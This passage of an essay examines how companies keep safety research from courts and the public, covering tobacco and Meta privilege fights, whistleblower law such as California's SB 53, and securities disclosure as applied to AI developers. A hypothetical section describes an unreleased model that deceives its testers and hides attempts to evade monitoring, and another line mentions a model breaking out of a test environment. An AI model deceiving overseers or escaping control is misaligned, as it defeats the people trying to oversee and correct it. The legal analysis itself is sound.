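The cigarette makers claimed protection for much more than legal advice. Their lawyers had reason to worry about research reaching a court. Ciresi and colleagues quote a 1970 letter in which David Hardy, one of the industry's outside lawyers, warned Brown & Williamson about documents showing that a company knew smoking was dangerous. He thought their effect on a judge and jury would "undoubtedly be devastating".

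In *Haines v. Liggett Group*, the family of a dead smoker asked for the papers on the "special projects", studies that industry lawyers had chosen for the Council for Tobacco Research. A special master reviewed more than 1,500 documents and found them privileged, and a magistrate judge agreed. In 1992 District Judge Sarokin overruled the magistrate and ordered the companies to hand over the papers.

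Judge Sarokin relied most on the lawyers' minutes of a meeting in September 1981. One lawyer said that the companies had put a researcher's work under the lawyers' control to protect it, and added, "We did not want it out in the open." Sarokin took this to mean that the industry had promised independent research while using privilege to hide unwelcome results.

An appeals court set the ruling aside months later, in September 1992, because Sarokin had considered material that the magistrate had not seen. The court also gave the case to a new judge because Sarokin's opinion created an appearance of bias, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Haines v. Liggett Group Inc., et al*. He had written that the tobacco industry "may be the king of concealment and disinformation". Neither reason meant that the documents were privileged, though the reversal was a serious setback for the plaintiffs.

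Four years later a smoker named Janet Sackman asked for 123 of the same documents in a New York case. Magistrate Judge Boyle (1996), in *Sackman v. Liggett Group, Inc*, read them and found no legal advice. The lawyers had been choosing and supervising research, which a scientist or an executive could have done. Liggett argued that the projects prepared evidence for future lawsuits and that the researchers were free to publish. Boyle pointed out that the industry paid for research for specific cases through separate accounts at a law firm. Published papers from the special projects also did not disclose that the work was meant for litigation.

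Boyle's reasoning is easier to reuse than Sarokin's because Boyle had to find only that the lawyers were not doing legal work, not that anyone had committed fraud.

### British American Tobacco's research files

BAT, the parent of Brown & Williamson, worried about research papers it held in Britain. The best-known account comes from the US government's racketeering case. In its *Letter of Request for International Judicial Assistance*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia asked a British court to have Andrew Foyle, a solicitor for BAT, questioned under oath. The letter sets out the government's reasons and states that they are allegations, not findings.

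In September 1985 the head of BAT's legal department and a colleague warned that plaintiffs suing Brown & Williamson could very likely obtain BAT's research papers. They recommended a full review of the files. According to minutes of a meeting with Foyle in May 1986, BAT's chairman did not want it to look as if the company had started destroying documents only when lawsuits became a real possibility. Those present therefore decided against a formal destruction policy. Scientists would instead tidy up their loose papers in a "spring clean", which could include destroying earlier drafts.

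In a March 1990 memorandum, Foyle told Australian lawyers to assume that Wills, BAT's Australian subsidiary, had received most of BAT's sensitive documents but that most of them, apart from the research reports, "will have been destroyed as a result of the new retention policy". In March 2002 an Australian judge concluded that the policy's main purpose had been to get rid of damaging documents under the cover of housekeeping. An appeals court overturned that judgment later that year. The US government also acknowledged, in Foyle's favour, that notes of a 1992 call record him warning that solicitors would be in contempt of court if documents were destroyed while a lawsuit was still active.

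In 1988 Foyle had given a BAT scientist different advice, about Buerger's disease, which damages blood vessels and is closely linked to smoking. He wrote that scientists at different BAT companies should communicate through the lawyers and mark their memos "Privileged and Confidential". Such a label doesn't make a memo privileged, but it leaves the other side to challenge the claim.

### Minnesota's sample of 834 documents

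Minnesota faced more than 200,000 withheld documents and challenged every claim of privilege. The trial court found enough evidence of fraud to justify examining the documents more closely, then had to decide how to review so many before the trial.

The court ordered the companies to sort the documents into 14 categories. The special master, Mark Gehan, drew a random sample of 834 documents, held four days of hearings and ruled on whole categories, without ruling separately on every document in the sample. Four categories lost their protection. McDermott calls this "crude butchery". Philip Morris had about three hours to defend 175 documents, or roughly a minute for each.

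McDermott has a point. A random sample of about 60 documents per category can show roughly how many of the privilege claims in that category are invalid, but not which ones. The trial court admitted that the companies would have to hand over some properly privileged documents. But reading each document would have taken a long time. In the later federal racketeering case, the judge allowed each side 500 challenges a month. At that rate, Minnesota would have needed more than 33 years to challenge 200,000 documents.

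Gehan's reasons matter more for future cases than his sampling. *Minnesota v. Philip Morris, Inc* (Imwinkelried and McCall, 1999) describes two. First, the companies had an "independent obligation" to study their product and warn customers, partly because they had publicly promised to do the research. They therefore had enough reason to do it without any lawsuit, and its main purpose was not legal. Second, the companies had sent research through a committee of lawyers to release good results and suppress bad ones. Gehan considered this a fraud on the public, which removed any protection the documents had.

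Privilege gave the companies even less protection in Congress. When a House committee demanded some of the disputed papers in late 1997, its chairman told the companies that he would not recognize their privilege claims and would start criminal contempt proceedings if they refused to hand the papers over.

### What the crime-fraud exception requires

Gehan's second reason is the crime-fraud exception. In the District of Columbia, the party that wants the documents must show probable cause to believe that the client consulted a lawyer to get help with a crime or fraud and misused the lawyer's advice or services. Probable cause means reasonable grounds, which is much less than proof. Some federal courts demand more and ask whether the fraud is more likely than not. The judge may read the disputed documents privately before deciding.

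The fraud also has to be continuing or still to come when the client gets the advice. A company that confesses an old fraud to its lawyer keeps the privilege. In September 2025, a federal magistrate judge rejected an attempt to obtain a Meta document in a lawsuit over generative AI because he found no authority for applying the exception to a document created after the alleged crime was complete (Hixson, 2025).

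Four other Meta documents show how differently judges can apply the exception. They are messages researchers sent each other between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta was already facing lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. According to the Superior Court of the District of Columbia, two of them pass on lawyers' advice to remove parts of the research that showed what Meta knew about teenagers' vulnerability, because government investigators could use those parts. A third is about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign studies. Judge Yvonne Williams ruled in October 2025 that the exception applied, because there was probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to obscure its liability. She said she was not deciding whether it had done so.

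Meta replied that these were "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

In January 2026 two courts in California refused to apply the exception to the same four documents. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta, summarizes their reasons. The federal court had sworn statements from the employees and found that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both still existed. The Los Angeles court held that lawyers may advise a company on what to study, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

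Meta asked the District's appeals court to overturn Williams's order. The court refused in July 2026 because she had made no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). This does not mean that the court thought she was right.

The California courts seem to have had better evidence, since Williams declined to consider the employees' statements. But under the California courts' approach, the exception mainly covers destruction and concealment in court, and most withholding involves neither. A lawyer could advise a company to drop a study or keep its results from parents, and that advice would stay secret, though plaintiffs could still get the study if it exists.

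### The 2023 chat at Meta's trial

A privilege claim also fails if the lawyer was not giving legal advice. At the states' trial, Meta tried to stop its former researcher Jason Sattizahn from testifying that company lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Gonzalez Rogers refused to block all of his testimony. In her view, a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is giving business advice, even if the advice concerns risk. She did protect one exhibit that was entirely a lawyer's legal opinion, and she doubted that Sattizahn's work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about Instagram and Facebook.

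Four days later Gonzalez Rogers applied the same test to a chat among Instagram staff from July 7, 2023. The chat is probably the fourth document in the District's case, since the date and subject match. A magistrate judge had let Meta black out parts of it. She overruled him in the middle of the trial, over the protests of Meta's lawyer, and the jury saw the full text.

MLex (2026) describes the chat. Staff had prepared slides on teenagers' safety for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and another executive. At least six company lawyers edited the slides. They removed figures showing that teenagers saw harmful material more often than adults did, and saw content about eating disorders 2.5 times as often. They also changed a statement that teenagers and parents "are worried about social media" to say that they "care deeply" about it. One employee guessed that the lawyers didn't want a paper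 trail to leaders who might have to testify. She also quoted a lawyer's instruction that the slides should create "no litigation exposure risk" for the two executives.

Mosseri said, "This is all news to me." He denied ever encouraging staff to bring him less information, and said that legal review was meant to give executives the best possible information. Francesco Fogu, a design director who had complained in the chat, testified that material cut from the start of the presentation appeared later in it. He added that the meeting led to Teen Accounts, a set of protections that Instagram launched in 2024.

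If Fogu is right, the executives saw the figures anyway. The employee's explanation is also a guess about the lawyers' motives. The instruction she copied is stronger evidence, because it gives litigation risk as the reason for the edits. It also suggests a kind of withholding that is hard to detect from outside, in which a company's leaders don't receive a finding and can truthfully say they never saw it.

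### 170,000 disputed documents

The ruling on the chat raised doubts about everything else Meta had withheld. The states settled the next day, but families and school districts were still suing, and they asked for a special master to check Meta's privilege claims. They cited a "culture of privilege abuse" and Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation that privilege logs use (Atkins, 2026, *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*).

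*Meta To Rereview MDL Privilege Claims Under Special Master* (Atkins, 2026) reported on October 20 that Meta had agreed to let an independent special master review potentially thousands of documents. The judge refused to let Meta use an AI tool to review the 170,000 documents in dispute. In November the plaintiffs asked her to punish Meta, alleging that it had wrongly withheld tens of thousands of documents and produced them only after the court ordered a review (Clough, 2026, *Meta's 'Privilege Abuse' Warrants Sanctions, MDL Judge Told*).

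Two earlier episodes make it harder to explain this one as a few mistakes, though large companies do make mistakes when they sort millions of files, and the rules require them to withdraw bad claims. *Judge Orders Meta to Review Privilege Claims After FTC Reported 'Shocking' Concession* (Law&Crime, 2022) reports that, in an antitrust case that year, the Federal Trade Commission said Meta had conceded that more than half of a sample of its privilege claims were unfounded. By March 2026, Meta had also withdrawn its claims over 73,841 documents in the social media cases, months after the deadline for gathering evidence (Atkins, *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log*, 2026). Even if a wrong claim eventually fails, it can keep a document from plaintiffs until they have finished questioning witnesses.

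### Wording, folders and retention rules

A company can keep research from spreading without claiming privilege, and the mildest way is to advise employees on wording. *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*, a guide for company lawyers cited in the Chamber's brief, tells employees to mark speculation as opinion and to avoid legal conclusions such as "this is negligence". This is reasonable, because one person's careless phrase can look like the company's settled view. But choosing words this carefully can also make a record less accurate, as when "worried" becomes "care deeply".

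Keeping a study in a closed folder stops colleagues without access from acting on its findings or leaking them. Reynolds took a similar approach with a paper document in the 1950s, when its law department advised against circulating Claude Teague's survey of cancer research. A closed folder doesn't protect a study from a court order, because the company still has the file and must search it.

Every large company needs retention rules, which set how long it keeps its files, and deleting old drafts on a schedule is normally lawful. But once a company is sued or can reasonably expect to be, it must preserve whatever may be relevant. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026), a comment on the Meta litigation, explains that advice to destroy evidence after that point is one of the clearest cases for the crime-fraud exception. Before that point, a company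 with a short retention period can legally delete a study, and no later court order can recover it.

### Should safety research have its own rule?

The usual defence of privilege is that lawyers prevent more harm than they hide. A client who fears that her questions will come out in court may not ask them, so no lawyer can tell her to stop. Williams herself quoted an old remark that half of a decent lawyer's job is telling would-be clients "that they are damned fools and should stop". The Chamber adds that companies need to know in advance which conversations will stay confidential. It objects that almost any advice on avoiding lawsuits makes a plaintiff's case harder to prove, so such advice could count as obscuring liability under Williams's test.

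This is a good argument for protecting advice, but it doesn't justify hiding studies. Imwinkelried and McCall propose a separate rule for those. They agree that the cigarette makers had to hand over their research, but think Gehan's reasoning would discourage other companies from long-term safety studies. They would protect such research under a privilege for "self-critical analysis", meaning a company's honest examination of its own failings. A company would lose this protection, as the cigarette makers would have, if it put the research "in issue" by disclosing part of it in a misleading way.

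The proposal would penalize misleading disclosures, but it would also encourage companies to disclose nothing. A company that found a danger and told no one could keep the whole study secret, while one that published a flattering summary would have to disclose its files. Under present law, plaintiffs can usually obtain the study itself in either case.

### What an AI developer could claim

Most AI safety work looks like the second of the three documents, a study that the company needed anyway. Developers test models to decide whether and how to release them, and they promise the public that they will. By Gehan's reasoning, that promise is evidence that the tests have a purpose other than litigation. Incident reviews are less clear, because a company may want both to fix the fault and to prepare for a lawsuit.

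| Material | Is a claim of protection plausible? |
|---|---|
| A lawyer's advice on whether the developer must report an incident | Yes, this is legal advice |
| Outside lawyers' notes of interviews with engineers after an incident | Yes, especially if a lawsuit is likely |
| A technical report on the incident that outside lawyers commissioned | Perhaps, if the developer didn't also need it to fix the problem |
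| Tests for dangerous abilities before release | Unlikely, because they are part of developing the model |
| Agents' logs and security alerts | No, they existed before any lawyer was involved |

In March 2022 a special master ordered Facebook to produce a large number of documents from its investigation of a data-sharing incident, and found that most of them were not protected work product (Mealey's (2022)). An AI developer that hires outside lawyers to run every incident review would probably face the same objection that the documents are not work product. Its claim to protection would be stronger if it ran two separate reviews, one by engineers to fix the fault and one by lawyers to prepare a defence, though plaintiffs could then expect to get the engineers' review.

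Privilege is more likely to hide how a developer decided what to investigate. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged a wider inquiry into the German wiki, and the messages that could settle the question might well be privileged. The crime-fraud exception would override privilege only if the lawyers' advice furthered a continuing or future deception. It does not cover a review of a past incident, which is why it did not apply in Hixson's ruling.

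The answer may also depend on where someone sues. Gonzalez Rogers noted that federal courts in California look at the primary purpose of a communication, while state courts there use a different standard, and a Los Angeles judge had restricted Sattizahn's testimony in a similar case. OpenAI faces suits in both state and federal courts, so the same internal review could stay secret in one case and be disclosed in another. Once a document is public, a ruling elsewhere in the company's favour helps it little, as Brown & Williamson found after Merrell Williams took its papers.

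## When do employees and journalists succeed in exposing research?

An employee who has read a study can describe it to a regulator or a reporter without waiting for a judge to rule on privilege. The best evidence on how often insiders speak up concerns financial fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who exposed them.

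According to an earlier version of the paper (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007), employees revealed 19% of the frauds, industry regulators 16%, the media 14%, auditors 14%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, 6%. People with an explicit duty to look for fraud found only 35% of the cases before Congress tightened the rules in 2002, and slightly more than half afterwards.

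Employees had no such duty, yet they uncovered more frauds than the auditors did, partly because they had better access to information. But about four in five frauds came to light in other ways, and the study could count only frauds that somebody exposed. Employees may matter more for exposing risk research, because false accounts eventually leave a shortfall that investors can notice, while an unpublished study can stay in a company's files without affecting anyone outside. The categories also overlap, because many leaks need both an employee and a newspaper, as Frances Haugen's did.

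Financial rewards for whistleblowers seem to help. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the money recovered. The 2007 version found that such rewards influenced detection without increasing frivolous suits. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* credits whistleblowers' tips with nearly $53 billion, or about 70%, of the civil fraud money the United States recovered from 1987 to 2023. The firm represents whistleblowers, and its figure measures money rather than the number of frauds. A dangerous test result at an AI developer usually costs the government nothing, so there would be no recovered money to share with the person who reported it.

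Fear of punishment discourages employees from exposing research. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that broad confidentiality agreements deter employees even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites this finding in arguing for stronger laws.

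### Why documents persuade

A company can deny what a former employee remembers and attack their motives, as Brown & Williamson did with Jeffrey Wigand. It found the papers Merrell Williams took much harder to dispute, because its own staff had written them. Facebook disputed the meaning of the slides Haugen leaked, but it could hardly deny that they existed.

The sources for the Axios report of November 2026 mostly described fears rather than particular test results, so Anthropic and OpenAI could respond with general statements about their caution.

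A reporter who receives a leaked document first has to establish that it is genuine, for example by comparing it with a second copy or showing it to someone who received the original. She also has to find out who wrote it and whether it was a draft. Then she has to understand what the study measured, which is easy to get wrong, as happened with the headline about "one in three teen girls". Finally, she should ask the company for comment and any later results, because her source chose which pages to hand over.

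A contract is much easier to check than a study. In autumn 2026 the Washington Post reviewed a contract that barred a Google DeepMind employee in Britain from ever criticising Google, and interviewed two current employees. Anyone could understand the clause, whereas a specialist may need days to interpret a safety test.

### When the danger breaks no law

Most US whistleblower laws, including California's general rule (section 1102.5 of its Labor Code), protect people who report that their employer broke the law. But a developer that discovers its model can deceive testers and keeps quiet about it may not have broken any law, unless a specific duty applies.

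Federal law protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the government. Workers in a few private industries, such as aviation and nuclear energy, have their own statutes. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current law would protect an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might break out of its test environment, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face, and warned a government agency.

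New York is an exception because it also protects reports of a danger to public health or safety, and significant harm to even one person is enough to qualify. Both points come from the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the most detailed analysis of California's new rules.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 complaint

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused, risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. The news site Vox reported on the agreements that May, and OpenAI backed down. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the threat to do so should not have been in its documents.

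In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked for an anonymous way to report risks and for freedom to go public if other routes failed.

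The Washington Post reported in July that whistleblowers had also complained to the SEC. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

The SEC can act on such a complaint without proving that anyone kept quiet, because merely imposing an agreement that bars people from reporting to the agency violates its Rule 21F-17. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. But the rule covers only reports to the SEC about possible breaches of securities law, so it would not protect a researcher who took a dangerous finding to a newspaper.

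The public learned about OpenAI's contracts from the 2024 disclosures, but not about its test results or any particular study. The disclosures also changed what former employees could safely say, which may matter for later leaks.

### What has happened since

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right, and that uncertainty may deter her former colleagues from reporting concerns, because they can't be sure it would be safe. After more dismissals at OpenAI that autumn, Koch (2026), who runs an organisation that helps AI whistleblowers, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to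 police themselves* that these later dismissals showed the risk of letting AI companies supervise themselves.

In October, Google faced a dispute similar to OpenAI's. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned over Google's military work and told the BBC that she was in principle barred from criticising the company for life. The same day, another former employee, Andreas Kirsch, posted the contract clause online. He had raised it inside Google in September in a formal protected disclosure, and says nothing changed. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*, a Google executive told staff nine days after the post that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google then dropped the lifetime part for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged.

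British law already voids any contract term that would block protected disclosures, including disclosures about dangers to health and safety. One DeepMind employee doubted that the clause was enforceable but thought it would still intimidate people, which fits the Government Accountability Office's finding about American agreements.

OpenAI and Google both backed down soon after the terms became public. Wiblin's explanation, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, is that AI companies fear their staff will decide they are the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. This is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers. It's less clear that the same pressure would make a company release a study, since a company gives up much less by dropping a contract clause.

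### What SB 53 protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) added whistleblower rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Some of the rules apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The act also creates two levels of protection for frontier developers' staff.

| | Any employee | "Covered" employee |
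|---|---|---|
| What she may report | A violation of the law, including SB 53 itself | Also a danger from a catastrophic risk, even if it breaks no law |
| Whom she may tell outside | A government or law enforcement agency, or a public body holding an inquiry | For such a danger, the state attorney general or a federal authority |
| Whom she may tell inside | A manager above her, or an employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem | For such a danger, a manager above her, or another covered employee with that authority |
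| Anonymous internal channel | Access is uncertain | Yes, at a large developer |

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, since theft of a model can count as such an incident. A narrow reading includes only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide which reading applies.

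**Violations of the act.** Employees at either level may report that their company failed to publish its safety framework, did not follow it, or missed the deadline for telling the state about a critical safety incident. They may also report that a large developer made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks. This last provision may be the most useful for exposing withheld research, because an employee who has seen an internal study can tell the attorney general that it contradicts the company's public statements.

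**Catastrophic risks.** A covered employee may also report a "specific and substantial danger" without pointing to a violation, but only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a person directs does not qualify, however large. Deaths that occur separately, such as suicides among a chatbot's users, might not count as a single incident.

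Under the act, a large developer must let covered employees report these dangers and violations anonymously through an internal channel. It must update the employee every month on what it is doing about the report and inform its board every quarter. The act does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify who made a report, which may be easy if only a small safety team can use the channel. It also does not specify who should run the channel. In-house lawyers would be a worrying choice, because their duty is to the company rather than to the employee.

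A researcher needs only good faith to use the channel, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. If she reports an honest hunch and the company identifies her and retaliates, she may have no claim under SB 53 even though she used the channel properly.

**Remedies.** An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask a judge to order the company to stop. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove that it would have done the same anyway. This rule would help in a dispute like the one over the dismissal of OpenAI's safety executive, where each side gives a different reason. The state can fine a company only up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest developer that counts as large. Fines for other violations of SB 53 can reach $1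 million.

### Who is left out, and why

SB 53 does not protect contractors or outside evaluation firms, although developers often hire contractors to test models. A full-time contractor on a long engagement could argue in court that she is an employee, but she might lose. The law protects most employees only when they report violations, and it does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

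There are reasons for narrow coverage. The Institute for Law & AI acknowledges that the people responsible for handling safety incidents are often the best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that SB 53 does not go far enough, but it also says legislators have to weigh companies' legitimate interest in their trade secrets.

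Disclosures to the press call for care because a test report might include model designs or instructions for a weapon. That risk is a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from telling the attorney general. But SB 53 does not require the attorney general's office to keep a contractor's report confidential. Adding that requirement would protect both the secrets and the contractor.

The argument about expertise also has limits, because an engineer outside the safety team may be the first to notice a model behaving strangely, as happens with ordinary software faults. She can tell a covered colleague, but she might not be protected for doing so unless she reasonably believes that someone has broken the law.

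### The federal bill at the end of 2026

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025, with sponsors from both parties, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a matching bill in the House. The bills would protect people who report violations of federal law on AI, security failures that could let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths to qualify.

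Under the bill, current and former employees and independent contractors could report to a regulator, the US attorney general, a member of Congress or a manager. They could not sign these rights away in an employment contract. Smulison sets out these terms in *The Future of AI Regulation*, written for the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for the bill. Unlike the SEC's programme, the bill offers no rewards.

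Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), who support the bill, warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that it could leave out evaluators a developer contracts to test its models, as well as employees who report violations of state AI laws. Sayidali and colleagues identify two more problems. The bill would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower but, unlike the SEC's rule, would not punish the company for imposing one. It is also unclear whether the bill treats taking back an employee's shares as retaliation. Kokotajlo faced both an agreement to keep quiet and a threat to his shares.

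The whistleblower bill had not passed by November 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress normally passes every year. But a vote to begin debating the defence bill failed in the Senate on July 14 for reasons unrelated to AI, and the Senate had still not taken it up in early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Grassley also tried in late September to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as still pending afterwards.

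Bills that have not passed expire when a new Congress begins in January. Democrats won both chambers in November, and whistleblower protection has support in both parties, so someone will probably reintroduce the bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

A different federal law could also weaken California's protections for employees who report breaches. Wiblin describes a leaked draft bill that would bar states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents, and he says Anthropic had been quietly circulating it. If Congress passed it, California employees could lose the right to report breaches of those duties, because the duties would no longer exist.

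### Europe's directive and reporting tool

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people than SB 53. It protects contractors, volunteers, shareholders and former staff who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and it also protects their relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. The EU's AI Act added its own rules to those fields, and protection for people who report breaches of them is set to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an online tool that lets people who work with a model's developer report suspected breaches anonymously.

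Like most American laws, the directive protects only reports of breaches, not of dangers in general. But the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignores a dangerous finding is more likely to be breaking a rule in the EU than in the US.

### A model that deceives its testers

Suppose a safety researcher at a large developer in San Francisco finds that an unreleased model gives its testers false explanations of what it is doing. She thinks the model is hiding attempts to get around the company's monitoring, and her manager wants to keep testing without telling anyone outside the company. She is almost certainly a covered employee. Who she can tell depends on how the deception happened and what the company has said.

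If the model deceived the company during ordinary work, in a way that subverted the company's controls and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the deception is a critical safety incident under SB 53. The company must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the researcher has reasonable cause to believe that the company missed the deadline, she may tell that office, the attorney general or another government agency.

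But if she found the deception in a test designed to provoke it, the act does not count it as an incident, even if the model fooled everyone. Since safety researchers often use such tests, this exception could cover many of their most worrying results. She would then have to show reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a specific and substantial danger that could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The behaviour itself qualifies, because the act lists evading a developer's control, but the scale of the harm is much harder to estimate from a laboratory test. If she can justify her estimate, she may report the danger to the attorney general or a federal authority, or to a manager or covered colleague with authority to act.

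Her position is stronger if the company has publicly claimed that its monitoring reliably catches such deception. She could then report that the company made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risks. She would only need to compare the claim with her results instead of predicting how many people might die. A colleague outside the safety team could make the same report.

SB 53 does not explicitly protect her in any of these situations if she tells a journalist. Telling a member of Congress is also risky, because it is unclear whether "federal authority" includes one. If she were a contractor, the act would probably not protect her at all.

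In New York, whose law also covers contractors, she could report the danger to a supervisor or a public body without having to estimate that it could cause 50 casualties. Connecticut has adopted whistleblower protections and internal reporting rules for AI, according to Tam, in *United States*. In most other states she would need to identify a violation of the law. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, she could also tell the SEC if the company had misled investors about the model. The finding alone would not be enough. If Congress passed the federal bill, she could tell federal officials or a member of Congress about a substantial and specific danger while working in any state.

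If she worked in the company's Paris office, she could use its internal channel, a French authority or the AI Office's tool. She would need reasonable grounds to think that the company had breached the AI Act or was very likely to. The model is unreleased, and most of the act's duties concern models on the European market, so her case would be easier if the company planned to release it there.

The directive also protects her if she goes to the press, but only if she has reported to an authority that did not act in time, usually within three months, or if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent danger. Her colleague in San Francisco would have no such explicit protection for giving a reporter the same test results.

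## Does investor-protection law make firms reveal the risks they know?

The SEC will pursue a researcher's report of a dangerous finding only if her employer misled investors. What a company must tell investors depends mainly on whether it sells shares to the public. Before its first public sale, called an initial public offering (IPO), a company must file a registration statement that describes its business, finances and risks. Buyers receive part of this statement, called the prospectus.

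An SEC rule requires a prospectus to include risk factors, the material reasons why the shares are a risky investment. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell. Another rule requires managers to describe known trends and uncertainties that could affect the company's results. Neither rule requires the company to publish its research, so a drug maker could describe a safety problem in one paragraph and keep the trial data to itself.

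### Section 11 and Rule 10b-5

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that the rules required. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by showing they investigated properly. That gives them a reason to ask about internal tests before the sale, although what they learn stays confidential.

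Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, covers a much wider range of statements, including those a private company makes when it sells shares to a few investors. But it requires more proof. Investors must show that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on the deception, and that it caused their loss.

The U.S. Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Macquarie* shows how much silence Rule 10b-5 permits. A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy, high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule that would sharply limit sulphur in ships' fuel from 2020, and investors said Macquarie never told them how badly this could hurt the business. Macquarie's shares fell about 41% in 2018, after it announced that customers were giving up storage. The Court held unanimously that silence alone does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the rule at issue, even if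 another SEC rule required the company to speak. Justice Sotomayor gave the example of a child who ate a whole cake and tells his parents only that he had dessert, which is a half-truth, whereas telling them nothing would be silence.

An AI developer that never mentions its tests for deceptive behaviour probably hasn't violated Rule 10b-5(b). But if it tells investors that its monitoring catches such behaviour when its own tests show otherwise, the investors may have a case.

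| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which statements | A registration statement | Any statement connected with a sale of securities, public or private |
| Silence about something the rules require | The company is liable if the fact is material | Not enough under Rule 10b-5(b) |
| The company's intent | Investors need not prove it | Investors must prove intent or recklessness |
| Last chance to sue | Three years after the public offering | Five years after the violation |

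### How large must a risk be?

In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a company had denied that it was negotiating a merger when it was. The Supreme Court held that whether an event that may never happen is material depends on its probability and magnitude.

Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion. One internal test suggests a 5% chance that it will have to withdraw its main model, which would cost it $40 billion. The expected loss is 0.05 × $40 billion = $2 billion, or 2% of the company's value. Another test indicates a 50% chance of a fault that would cost $20 million to repair, an expected loss of $10 million, or 0.01%. The first finding is probably material and the second probably isn't, though the second problem is ten times as likely. Judges don't apply a fixed percentage, and they consider what investors already know.

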